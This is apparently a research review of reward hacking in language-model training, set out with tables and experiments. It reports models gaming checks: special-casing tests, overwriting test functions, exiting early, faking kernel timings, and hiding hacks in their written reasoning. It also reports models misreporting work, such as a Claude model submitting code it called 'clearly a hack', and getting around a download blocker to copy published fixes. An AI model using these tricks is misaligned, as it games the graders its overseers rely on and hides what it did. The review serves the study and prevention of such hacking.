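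Much of the cheating seems to have started before the speed reward had any effect. The 14-billion-parameter model hacked in about 20% of its Level 2 outputs at the start of reinforcement learning, when it had learned about kernels only from its original training and from imitating 8,000 examples by GPT-5. The rate fell to about 3% by the end of reinforcement learning. On Level 1 tasks, the trained model hacked in 1.7% of cases.

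These rates are probably too low, because the check catches only programs that run no new kernel. A program that ran a kernel to copy the library's result would pass the check.

Woo and colleagues provide similar evidence. They trained two versions of their model, each of which began by imitating a different model. They scored both versions twice, first by comparing outputs alone and then by also requiring the code to be a genuine kernel. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which at least one of ten attempts succeeded.

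| Stage of training | Level 1, outputs only | Level 1, genuine kernels | Level 2, outputs only | Level 2, genuine kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 25 | 23 | 56 | 0 |
| After imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 60 | 54 | 67 | 13 |
| The same model after speed-rewarded training | 81 | 78 | 77 | 23 |
| After imitating GPT-OSS 120B | 73 | 64 | 25 | 13 |
| The same model after speed-rewarded training | 78 | 76 | 30 | 23 |

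Woo and colleagues emphasize that requiring genuine kernels lowers the first version's final score on Level 1 by only 3 points, and they take this as a sign that the model learned to work without shortcuts. The Level 2 results support this much less, because the same requirement lowers the score by 54 points.

But the speed reward didn't create that gap, which was 56 points before any training and 54 points both before and after the speed-rewarded stage. In the version that imitated GPT-OSS 120B, the gap shrank from 12 points to 7. The reward required genuine kernels throughout, so these numbers don't show what a speed reward would have done without that fairly strong check. The gap also doesn't measure the share of attempts that were hacks, because a task counts toward it only if every passing attempt out of ten broke the rule.

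Woo and colleagues also varied how much the reward depended on speed. They trained one model with a reward for correctness alone, another with a reward only for the speed of correct code, and four with mixtures of the two. All six were rewarded only for genuine kernels. Each model produced at least one genuine kernel in ten tries on every Level 1 task. The model trained for correctness alone solved 70% of the tasks, and the one trained only for speed solved 65%.

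With this check in place, rewarding speed alone did not stop the model from writing real kernels. But all six runs scored 100%, so the scores can't show smaller differences, such as whether two or five of the ten attempts broke the rule. The Level 1 tasks also leave little room for partial work, since each has only one operation.

### What the teams counted

Published hack rates cover only a small part of what these teams observed. Even *CUDA-L1*, which gives the most precise count, describes four kinds of hack but counts only one of them.

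Later teams built precautions into their rewards, partly because of these reports. *CUDA Agent* (2026), which trains a kernel-writing agent, notes that earlier work suffered from hacking and replaces the raw speedup with a fixed score of −1, 1, 2 or 3. Cheng and colleagues treat any use of a forbidden library operation as a complete failure. *AMDKernelVault* (2026), a project on kernels for AMD's GPUs, limits the speed bonus to 1.5 points, which a kernel reaches at a speedup of 4×. It also gives 0.4 points to code that compiles but returns wrong answers. Baronio and colleagues abandoned this kind of partial credit after their model began optimizing for it. Results from runs with more precautions are weaker evidence of how a model would behave without them.

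All of these counts come from GPU kernels, where the library already contains a correct and fairly fast answer that a model can call. They are therefore weaker evidence about speed rewards for ordinary programs, such as solutions to the contest problems that Chambon and colleagues used or the C++ programs in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*.

The last table groups the hacks by the part of the grader that allowed them. Its final column gives the likely incentive under a pass/fail reward with the same correctness check and task rules.

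| Part exploited | Hack | Would a pass/fail reward encourage it? |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | Moving work to a second stream | No |
| Timer | Delaying the computation until the timer stops | No |
| Correctness check | Returning stored results for new inputs | Rarely, since it takes extra code and often fails |
| Correctness check | Using the reference answer left in memory | Yes |
| Correctness check | Skipping the computation in one mode | Yes, if the output still passes |
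| Task rule | Shrinking the problem | Rarely, since the main gain is speed |
| Task rule | Copying, inheriting or falling back on the library version | Yes |
| Task rule | Adding a kernel that never runs or does nothing useful | Yes |
| Task rule, in some studies | Writing a kernel for only the easy steps | Yes |

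## Training runs that rewarded passing tests

The last column of that table lists predictions of what models would do if speed earned them nothing. Several groups have trained models this way, rewarding them only for passing tests, apart from small bonuses for correct formatting. The models hardly ever cheated in some of these runs but cheated on nearly every attempt in others.

### Four ways to pass without solving the task

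Suppose again that a model must write a sorting function, and that the grader has two tests. The first passes if the function turns the list 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. The second passes if it turns 5, 4 into 4, 5.

Special-casing, or hard-coding, means writing the expected answers into the program. For example, a function that is supposed to sort lists could return [1, 2, 3] when given [3, 1, 2], return [4, 5] when given [5, 4], and return any other list unchanged. If those two lists are the only tests, the function passes without sorting anything.

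An early exit ends the test program with the code for "success" before the program compares any results. This trick works when the grader checks only the exit code, a number that every program returns to the operating system when it ends.

Python lets programmers define what "equal" means for new kinds of object. An always-equal object is defined so that every equality comparison with it comes out true. The function returns this object, so the grader's check that the result equals 1, 2, 3 succeeds, as would a check against any other list.

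In test editing, the model changes the tests themselves. If it can write to the test file, it can replace the expected answer 1, 2, 3 with 3, 1, 2, so that returning the list unchanged passes. It can also define a function that has the same name as the grader's test function but checks nothing.

Engineers can protect the grader from the last three hacks by requiring a returned value, comparing results as text, and restoring the original test files before grading. Special-casing is harder to block because the program gives the right answer for every input the grader tries, so only new inputs will expose it.

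Hu and colleagues ran into this problem. Their stricter grader calls the function in a separate process and compares the returned values as text, but it uses the same test inputs as the ordinary grader. In one set of runs, two Qwen models passed some tasks under both graders, mainly by special-casing. The study's confirmed hack rates exclude these cases.

### A test function the model could overwrite

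In one of the clearest experiments, mentioned earlier, the model could overwrite the function that tested it. The researchers trained Qwen3 4B, a small open model, on 992 medium and hard exercises from the programming site LeetCode. The prompt named the test function but didn't say that the model could replace it. If the model's code defined a function with that name, the grader ran the model's version.

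Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. It discovered the loophole after about 80 to 100 of the 200 training steps. By the end, about 79% of its answers to new problems were successful hacks, which passed the model's own test function but failed the real tests. In another 14%, the model overwrote the test function even though its solution was correct. When the researchers trained the same model with the loophole closed, its hack rate stayed at about zero.

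The 14% are consistent with the argument that a pass/fail reward gives a model nothing extra for hacking a task it can solve, because that argument compares attempts at a single task, while training adjusts one model for all tasks at once. At the start, the model solved the training problems only about 20% of the time, so overwriting the function was the easiest way to get a reward on most of them. The habit then seems to have spread to problems the model could solve. Training did nothing to discourage it there, because a correct answer earned the same reward with or without the overwritten function.

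The experiment also had few tasks on which every honest attempt passes, which is where the argument applies most strongly. The researchers had removed any problem that the model already solved in 16 out of 16 tries.

In some runs, correct answers with an overwritten function became rarer toward the end of training, and plain hacks replaced them. This is to be expected, because once the model's own function decides the result, the reward no longer depends on whether the rest of the code is right, and training stops reinforcing correct solutions.

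The wording of the prompt also affected the result. In a single run with a more detailed description of the test function, the hack rate reached only about 21%.

### When honest work earns almost nothing

Hu and colleagues trained four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, for 500 steps on contest problems that were mostly too hard for them. In the first set of runs, the prompt described three hacks: early exits, objects that compare as equal to anything, and configuration files that turn failures into passes. The share of programs that passed the ordinary grader rose, while the share that passed the strict one stayed near zero, so almost all the passing programs were hacks, mainly early exits.

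The researchers also varied the instructions that followed these descriptions, from asking the model to hack to forbidding it. Forbidding hacking delayed and modestly reduced it, but all four models still learned to hack.

In a second set of runs, the models first trained on artificial documents about how test programs work, and the prompt didn't mention hacking. All four again learned to hack. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly used early exits, while the larger Qwen model mostly used a configuration file. The smaller Qwen model started hacking later and did it less often.

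These hacks were also hard to spot from what the models wrote about their work. In the second set of runs, Gemma's and Llama's written reasoning hid or disguised nearly all of the confirmed hacks, and the Qwen models' reasoning hid or disguised about 30%. The reward checked that the reasoning was present and correctly formatted, but not its content, so the models earned nothing for concealment.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses a setup in which honest work earns even less. Its 103 coding problems have deliberately incorrect tests, so correct programs fail, while programs that exit early or special-case the tests pass. The prompt hints at both methods. Researchers can use this setup to produce models that hack and study them alongside models trained on a repaired version. But it can't be used to estimate how often models would hack in ordinary training, where most tests are right and honest solutions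 earn some reward.

Hacking learned in training can carry over to other tasks. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b in coding environments with exploitable graders. They then tested it on ImpossibleBench, a separate benchmark whose tests contradict the task description, so that only a hack can pass. The model's hack rate rose from 3% before training to 38% after it on one set of problems, but only slightly on another set, which uses bugs from real software projects.

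Khursheed and colleagues also tested whether teaching a model good character first would prevent hacking. They trained copies of gpt-oss-20b to follow a written set of rules, including one against gaming evaluations. These copies still learned to hack the coding tasks, even when the researchers kept rewarding them for following the rules during the coding training.

### Twenty-six loopholes

The nonprofit research group EleutherAI expected a similar result but didn't get it. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed grader, and a secure grader shows which passes are genuine. Some exploits are trivial, such as adding a particular comment. A harder one lets the submitted code change the test inputs before the grader computes the expected answers. The problem descriptions contain hints, disguised as specifications,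 logs or error messages, from which a model could in principle infer the exploit.

The group trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and tried many variations of the training method. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. In one run, the gap between the flawed graders' scores and the secure grader's score grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Even this gap overstates the hacking, because many of the programs counted as hacks were honest attempts with bugs that the flawed tests missed.

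These models belong to the same family as the 4-billion-parameter model that learned to overwrite its test function within 100 steps. One possible reason for the difference is that every problem in that experiment had the same loophole, so the same trick worked on all of them. With 26 types of exploit, a trick that earns a reward on one problem usually fails on the next. This is probably not the whole explanation, since EleutherAI also varied the mix of exploits and still saw little hacking.

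The starting model also affects how readily a trained model uses exploits without being asked. EleutherAI next trained several models to imitate 371 examples covering 13 of the exploit types, then tested the models on the other 13. When the prompt asked for hacks, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used about 25%, but Qwen used fewer than 5%.

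### A few cheating examples

Models often imitate worked examples before reinforcement learning begins, and some of those examples may contain hacks. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured how much such hacks matter, using a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 2, 3 and 7 can make 13 (2 × 3 + 7).

The model receives one file with the numbers, the target and a blank space for the answer, and a second file with the test. It can edit both, so it can cheat by changing the target to an easier one or by making the test always report success. Because a computer can check the arithmetic exactly against the original problem, the researchers could identify every hack, including kinds they hadn't expected.

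They first trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack, and the former reached a hack rate of about 60%. The other six got better at the game instead, even though they could also have edited the test.

The researchers then prepared worked examples for the models that hadn't learned to hack. They collected about 16,000 solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer. They kept the 15,599 that passed the test, which is a common way to select training examples. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were hacks. The filter couldn't remove them because it used the same test that o4-mini had cheated. Any set of examples selected with weak tests could contain hacks for the same reason.

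After imitating these examples, the models still had a hack rate of nearly zero. But several of them learned to hack within about 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B ended with hack rates above 96%.

Llama3.1-8B had been trained to imitate the same examples and stayed near zero. Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. The researchers suggest that the differences come from the models' size, design and original training data, but they didn't test these explanations separately.

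The examples also influenced which trick the models used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct edited the test file in essentially all of its hacks, as o4-mini sometimes had. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack without any examples, always changed the target instead of the test.

Khalifa and colleagues also gave three smaller models 2,000 examples each and varied only the share that were hacks. The models began to hack earlier when more of the examples were hacks. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80% whether the share was 5%, 10% or 20%. Qwen2.5-3B leveled off at about 19% when 5% of its examples were hacks, well below the 60% that the instruction-tuned version of the model reached with no examples. Training on examples that were mostly not hacks may therefore have reduced the hacking.

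Removing every cheating example may not be enough either. In another experiment, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini short coding tasks that each had one wrong test, and told it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them. It special-cased in 28% of its answers. The researchers then trained the model on only the honest answers, with the instruction to special-case removed from the prompts. On new tasks of the same kind, the model special-cased more often than before this training.

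This likely happened because training reinforced a focus on the tests along with the honest code. Half of the reasoning that came with the honest answers mentioned the tests, and about a third included an intention to pass them.

The effect may be narrow. The training used imitation of just 146 examples, not reinforcement learning. Two other models that already special-cased often, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, did so less after training on the same examples. The researchers don't believe this mechanism explains why today's leading models hack. But the result suggests a limit on what a perfect grader could achieve, because rewarding the final code also reinforces the reasoning that led to it.

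### Looking up the fix

In tasks based on real software bugs, a model can also find the published fix and copy it. Better tests can't catch this, because the copied code is correct. The kernel programs that called PyTorch's version of an operation similarly relied on a correct answer that was already available to the model.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how this hack developed during training. The team knew that a project's stored history might contain the fix, so it removed the links and labels that lead to later versions. This worked at first, but later in training, as the model became more capable, it reconnected the project to GitHub, the site that hosts the original, or downloaded a fresh copy with the history included.

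The model needed the internet to install software and read documentation, so the team blocked only some commands instead of cutting off access entirely. The blocker rejects any command containing both a link to a code repository and a word such as "git", "curl" or "wget", which are tools for downloading code and files. The model receives a message that the action is prohibited. After reading records of the model's attempts, the team concluded that the blocker had effectively eliminated the hacking. The team compared runs with and without the blocker but gives no hack rate for either.

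A rule like this catches only the routes that its designers thought of. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on Xiaomi's MiMo models, describes another. The model had to fix a bug in pytest, a popular testing tool. It used Python's ordinary installer to install a version that already contained the fix, then read the installed code. The install command contains no repository link and none of the three words, so the Qwen Team's rule, as described, would have allowed it.

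*Maco-RL* (2026) reports that, in early training runs, models recovered the missing code without the internet, from the project's history or from copies left elsewhere on the machine. In one case, the model copied it from a folder that the project's build process had created. The researchers then removed these copies and the revealing parts of the history. They also began restoring the test files before grading, so that a model's edits to them couldn't change its score.

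All three reports come from developers who were training models to do useful work and hadn't built the loopholes on purpose. But none includes the share of attempts that used a published fix.

### Special-casing in Claude models

In a 2025 system card, a report on safety tests of its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model, Anthropic said that the model sometimes special-cased tests or edited them to match its code's output. The company attributed the special-casing to reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

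The model usually tried several general solutions first and special-cased only after those failed repeatedly. This fits the argument that a pass/fail reward encourages hacks mainly where honest attempts fail. Anthropic also says user testing missed the behavior because it was rare in normal use and appeared mostly after many failed attempts. Automated classifiers found it in the training records.

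The later system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 gives hack rates for two training environments. Anthropic measured the rates with classifiers that flag suspicious outputs.

| Model | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13% | 2% |

Claude Sonnet 3.7's rate in the first environment was more than 13 times its rate in the second, so an average of the two would describe neither well. The system card's examples are coding tasks in which the code has to pass tests, but the environments may also reward other things.

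In one example, Claude Opus 4 couldn't work out why a test expected the value 10. It added a special case that returned 10, commented that this was "clearly a hack", tried a few other approaches, and submitted the hack anyway. In another, it decided a test was wrong and wrote code that checked which test function was running and produced the expected error only during that test.

These rates also depend on how Anthropic looked for hacks. It compared its classifiers with hidden tests on a separate set of coding problems, chosen because Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to hack them. Claude Sonnet 3.7's hack rate was 44% by the classifiers and 23% by the hidden tests. Claude Sonnet 4's was 4% by the classifiers and 12% by the hidden tests. Hidden tests can miss special-casing that doesn't affect their results, and they can fail honest code that has a bug.

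In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder to reduce as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage bad behavior. That month, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 included a review of reward hacking and lying in training environments.

### From near zero to near total

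The table below lists hack rates from runs that rewarded passing tests. Each rate is a share of attempts, but the tasks and detection methods differ.

| Model | Loophole | Earlier training on hacks | Hack rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | none | none | about 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | overwritable test function | none | about 79% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | editable test and problem files | none | about 60% |
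| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | editable test and problem files | none | did not learn to hack |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | editable test and problem files | 1.2% of examples | about 96% |
| Llama3.1-8B | editable test and problem files | 1.2% of examples | near 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | exploitable coding environments | none | 38% on one set of new, impossible tasks |

The first two rows differ only in the loophole, and opening it raised the hack rate from about zero to 79%. The two rows for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct differ only in the examples the model imitated beforehand. The Llama model imitated the same examples and had the same loophole as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but it hardly hacked. The loophole, the earlier training and the starting model can each move the hack rate across almost its whole range, even when the reward stays pass/fail.

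The highest rates come from experiments designed to make hacking possible and easy to measure, so they don't indicate what is typical. But the 54% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 comes from a company's own training environment, and it is higher than the 32.8% of programs in which *CUDA-L1* found its timer trick. The two figures come from different models, tasks and detection methods, so comparing them doesn't establish which reward is more robust. They do show that hacking can be that common without a timer to exploit.

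## Audits of how often test suites accept wrong code

How often models would hack in ordinary training depends partly on how often ordinary tests accept wrong code. Several groups have audited existing test suites to measure this, usually without training a model.

### Attacking the tests for bug fixes

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Shreshth Rajan examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of bugs from real Python projects. The audit handles each task in four steps:

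1. An attacker model reads the bug report, the tests that a fix must pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference solution. It writes up to three patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug.
2. The benchmark's own grader runs the patches that the attacker rates as likely to pass.
3. A script compares each passing patch with the reference solution and throws out copies.
4. Another model writes a short program that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan runs it on the reference solution and on the patch, and compares the results.

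A different result on a single input is enough for the task to count as hackable.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 14 tasks had a passing patch, but on three of them the only passing patches matched the reference solution except for some formatting. The first version of the audit, from June 2026, counted all 14 tasks and reported a hackable share of 28.6%. A later revision removed those three, leaving 11 tasks, or 22.4%.

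The hacks could be crude. One bug in Django, a web framework, affected how it handled binary data from a database. The test used the word "memoryview" as its data, so the attacker's patch returned that word for any data of this type. The patch passed because the test tried only one value, and it did not alter the grader's files or process.

### One set of tests, several hackable shares

Rajan repeated the attack with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and then again without showing the model any of the reference solution. The table gives the share of the 49 tasks that were hackable, averaged over three runs for Sonnet 5.5. The last column counts a task only if the patch and the reference solution disagree on a case that the bug report describes.

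| Attacker | Disagree on any input | Disagree on a case in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the solution | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the solution | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the solution | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Every row uses the same tests, so the share of tasks found hackable depends on the attacker as much as on the tests. The share is also a lower bound, because more attempts find more hacks. Each run with the stronger attacker found 28 or 29 hackable tasks, but the three runs together found 35.

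The bottom row most closely resembles training, where the model doesn't see the reference solution. But a model in training makes many more attempts than this attacker did and learns from the ones that succeed.

The two columns differ so much because a patch can behave differently from the reference solution without being wrong. In another Django task, the reported bug occurred when a program passed in an empty list. One of the attacker's patches fixed this, but the reference solution also handled other empty collections, so the audit counts the patch as different. When Rajan counted only patches that a human reader had labeled as hacks, Sonnet 4's share fell to 16.3%. Nobody read and labeled Sonnet 5.5's patches. All 49 tasks come from two projects.

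### Attacking terminal tasks

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) tested a much larger collection of 1,968 command-line tasks. They told three leading models to look for shortcuts but didn't show them the grader's code. The models found hacks for 323 tasks, or 16%. Another model judged which passing attempts were hacks, and the researchers checked 49 of the hackable tasks by hand and found no false alarms.

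One task asked for a virtual display that supports three screen resolutions. An attacker replaced the program that reports the resolutions with a script that printed the three expected lines. The grader ran the script and accepted its output.

This 16% isn't comparable with Rajan's 57.8%. Zhong and colleagues' attackers saw neither the tests nor the solution, and a pass counted as a hack only if the judge decided the model hadn't done the task.

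### Wrong fixes in training data

All of these attackers had instructions to cheat. To see what tests accept from models that are trying to solve the task, Rajan examined 5,016 records of coding attempts released by the SWE-smith project. The project's developers had kept each record because its patch passed the tests, and they used the records to train a model by imitation.

Rajan compared 873 of these patches with the reference solutions, excluding identical patches. Of the 873, 19.4% gave a different answer from the reference on a case described in the bug report. A model then reviewed those patches and judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. Most of the other differences were harmless, such as order or format.

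One of the wrong fixes recognized the random numbers that the tests would generate and looked up the answers in a table. Another made a login service stop checking for an encrypted connection. The tests accepted both the lookup table, which is special-casing, and the missing security check, which could be an honest mistake.

The same method found that 5.4% of 485 patches in R2E-Gym, another public training set, were wrong fixes. In NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, the rate was 2.3% among 384 patches, partly because Rajan applied a stricter review. The rate would have been 4.4% if he had counted every patch that either of two screening models flagged as wrong. In two of the nine confirmed cases, the tests checked only unrelated changes that the project's developers had bundled with the fix, so a patch could earn full reward without fixing the bug.

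All the reviewers were Claude models, and no person labeled any of these cases. On the SWE-smith patches, the first model judged 60 patches wrong. A second model agreed on 56 of those and judged another 32 wrong. The share of patches judged wrong is therefore 6.4% if both models have to agree and 10.5% if one is enough.

### Passing results that break the task's requirements

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 4,487 passing attempts by leading models on five benchmarks. For each attempt, a model lists the task's requirements and writes new tests for those that the code may violate. Tests written by models are often wrong. When Rajan had a model write tests to block hacks, the reference solution failed 61.9% of them. TestJack therefore keeps a test only if the reference solution passes it. A second model then checks that the task asks for the behavior being tested.

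The new tests rejected 34.4% of the passing attempts, but the rate varied widely between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Where its tests come from | Passing attempts | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | the original bug fix | 805 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | written for the benchmark | 55 | 18.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | the original code change | 751 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | written for the benchmark | 2,848 | 43.5% |
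| SWE-Marathon | written for the benchmark | 28 | 53.6% |

DeepSWE accounts for 80% of the rejections, so the overall figure mostly reflects that benchmark. In one of its tasks, a program had to save compressed data in less space than a simpler method needed. One attempt cut off the end of the data whenever it was too long. This made the file unreadable, but the official test measured only the file's length.

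Rajan also checked 1,344 passing DeepSWE attempts and confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. Yet 542 (about 40%) behaved differently from the reference solution on a requirement in the task description. That is close to TestJack's 43.5%, although the two audits used different models and attempts, so they seem to disagree mainly about which differences count as wrong. Rajan required three separate model verdicts against a patch, and his last review classified some of the remaining differences as harmless and others as uncertain. Both audits rely on models to judge which differences are wrong, so the true share of wrong attempts among those that pass DeepSWE's tests is very uncertain.

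### From hackable tasks to actual hacks

On SWE-bench Verified, the share of hackable tasks was much higher than the rate of wrong passes. With Sonnet 5.5 attacking, 57.8% of Rajan's 49 tasks were hackable, while TestJack rejected 7.6% of the passing attempts on the full benchmark. Some of this gap arises because the first figure counts tasks and the second counts attempts. The models in TestJack's sample were also not told to cheat, and an honest fix often passes.

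On DeepSWE, by contrast, the rate of wrong passes is higher than the share of hackable tasks. Sonnet 5.5 found hacks for only 9 of 112 tasks, or 8%, when it had one try with the tests visible and one without. TestJack's rate of wrong passes is more than five times as high. Models trying to solve a long task can overlook a requirement that an attacker never thought to exploit, so the hackable share is not an upper limit on wrong passes either.

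Rajan also looked for signs of hackable tasks in the published results of 134 coding systems. On tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack, the systems' pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of this gap arose because Sonnet 5.5 had found hacks mainly on tasks that are easy to pass by any method. A smaller effect remained after he accounted for this and combined three runs of the attack.

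None of these comparisons involves training. The June version of the audit called for an experiment that does, and Zhang (2026) ran one in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 250 short Python problems. Zhang rewarded some copies of the model using the original tests, about three per problem, and others using about 100 automatically generated tests per problem. Everything else was the same.

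Before training, Zhang sampled 16 answers to each problem and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the generated ones. This count predicted well which problems would later reward such answers, with a rank correlation of 0.80. About half of the rewarded answers that failed the generated tests were definitely wrong.

But the share of these answers didn't grow over 400 training steps. On new problems, the models trained on the weak tests scored only 0.2 percentage points below the others. The model seems to have kept making the mistakes it already made, which the tests kept accepting, without learning to exploit gaps in the tests.

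In the earlier experiment, where the model could overwrite the test function, one trick worked on every problem. But a wrong program that happens to pass one problem's three tests is usually useless on the next problem, so training has no general trick to reinforce. A larger model or a longer run might still find one, such as special-casing any tests the model can see.

### Looking for a similar audit of speed graders

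Rajan audited bug-fixing tests by attacking many tasks and comparing the results with known correct solutions. No published audit seems to do the same for speed graders, though the nearest studies each cover part of this.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, tested whether correct reference solutions to 740 optimization tasks still count as faster when someone runs them again. They ran each solution three times on each of four types of machine and applied each benchmark's own rules. The solution met those rules every time on 411 of 498 tasks in SWE-fficiency, 39 of 102 in GSO and 11 of 140 in SWE-Perf. SWE-Perf's result was so low because the typical improvement there was close to zero. These timers can fail to reward good code, a problem that is much less common with plain correctness tests. The study doesn't measure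 how often the timers reward bad code.

Other audits recheck kernels that a speed grader has already accepted. In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) rechecked 2,638 kernels from the example data that Liu and colleagues released with *Dr. Kernel* and found at least one fault in 62.1%. Checks that don't depend on a numerical tolerance failed 39.5% of the kernels. Most of these kernels failed because they returned an ordinary number when the input contained an infinity or an invalid number, where the reference program would have returned an infinity or an invalid number too. Without this check, the 39.5% falls to 8.7%.

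One of the faulty kernels shows how a speed reward can favor an error that the correctness check misses. The kernel multiplied matrices with a recorded speedup of about four times, but it was fast because it stored every result in the same block of memory, so a second call would overwrite the first answer. A test that looks at one result at a time can't catch this error.

Wrong kernels can also pass by accident. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) describes two that passed KernelBench's check by returning only zeros, though no training had pushed the model to do this. The correct values were so small that zero fell within the tolerance.

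Task rules make the audit results even harder to interpret. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested six kernel graders, some of them reconstructed from published descriptions. On the two main sets of kernels, 56% to 71% of the accepted programs that the audit could classify were faulty. Only 4% to 10% of the accepted programs, depending on the grader, produced wrong output. The main fault was leaving the core computation to a library, which the audit prohibited but the original prompts had not banned in general. Human reviewers allowed library use if the program declared it, and estimates of the faulty share from their reviews were lower, at 44% to 52%.

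The audit found no program that cheated the timer, but this is weak evidence that none did. The audit missed a test program that Li and colleagues had built to hide work in a second stream, the trick that *CUDA-L1* found in 82 programs.

Only Zhong and colleagues attacked a speed grader directly. They told Gemini 3.1 Pro to cheat on a KernelBench matrix multiplication without showing it the grader's code, and counted an attempt as successful if the reported speedup was at least 12 times. Gemini succeeded in 76% of 49 attempts, and Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 61%. Gemini succeeded in 39% of attempts on 77 terminal tasks with pass/fail tests. The comparison supports the claim that speed graders are easier to cheat, but it includes only one kernel task, compared with 77 varied terminal tasks.

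That single task represents others too, because KernelBench uses the same grader for all its simplest tasks. A program that replaces the timing function can fake a speedup on any of them. By contrast, *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), a collection of hacks of terminal tasks, describes the hacks as specific to each task. Training can most easily reinforce a trick that works everywhere, as the overwritten test function showed. Any part of a grader that many tasks share, including the timer, could allow such a trick.

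## How often finished models cheat on each kind of task

The attackers in these audits had instructions to cheat. Other researchers give finished models ordinary instructions and count how often they cheat. The models weren't being trained on the reported scores, so these hack rates reflect the models' existing habits and the loopholes they found. The rates can't show what the models would have learned from a speed reward or a pass/fail reward.

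Habits can also carry over from one kind of task to another, as Khursheed and colleagues found with gpt-oss-20b. A model that learned to cheat tests during training may also cheat timers, so a high hack rate on speed-scored tasks could come partly from pass/fail training.

Many of these evaluations show a model its score and let it try again. Retrying favors high-scoring code, including hacks, within a single task, but it does not change the model itself.

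### Rejected kernels at NVIDIA

Lin and colleagues at NVIDIA built SOL-ExecBench from 235 kernel tasks. The benchmark scores each kernel by comparing its running time with the shortest time the hardware should allow. A kernel that matches an already optimized baseline scores 0.5, one that reaches the hardware limit scores 1, and one that fails the correctness check scores 0.

The team ran AI agents on every task to produce the baselines. Automatic checks and a language model that read the code rejected 589 of the agents' submissions (14.5%) as hacks.

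| Hack | Submissions | Share of the 589 | Main opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing in lower precision | 259 | 44% | Correctness check |
| Altering the timing functions | 134 | 23% | Timer |
| Hiding work on another stream | 100 | 17% | Timer |
| Reusing stored output | 67 | 11% | Correctness check |
| Others | 29 | 5% | Mixed |

About 40% of the rejected submissions attacked the timer directly, by altering the timing functions or hiding work on other streams. The share could be as high as 45%, because the remaining 29 submissions include some that hid work in background threads.

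The timer accurately measured the speed of the lower-precision kernels, the largest group, and of those that reused stored output. The kernels that reused output computed the answer once, during the correctness check, and then only copied it each time the timer ran them.

Fewer than half of the rejected submissions exploited the timer, but nearly all of them cheated to get a faster time, which would gain them nothing under a pass/fail reward. By contrast, none of the hacks that Tehrani and colleagues listed exploited the timer.

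At least one of the faults could have been an honest mistake. A GPU can record a series of operations and replay them later with less overhead. In one submission, the kernel ran on a different stream from the one being recorded, so the recording was empty. The first run computed the right answer and passed the correctness check, but the timed replays did no work.

The 14.5% is also a share of submissions in a search, so the attempts were not independent. The agents worked in rounds, and each new group could build on solutions judged valid in the round before. A hack could spread this way only if it escaped detection.

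### A speed target that removes most hacks

In GSO, the software optimization benchmark, models try to speed up real projects such as NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. A patch succeeds if it passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of a human expert's speedup.

GSO's developers used GPT-5 to look for hacks. They gave it the tests, the expert's patch and the model's patch, asked for a verdict several times, and took the majority verdict. They tuned this detector by manually checking hundreds of the hacks it found.

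On average, the detector judged 30% of a model's attempts to be hacks. Hacks that also passed the correctness tests made up 18% of attempts. Only 1–5% of attempts were hacks that met the speed requirement too.

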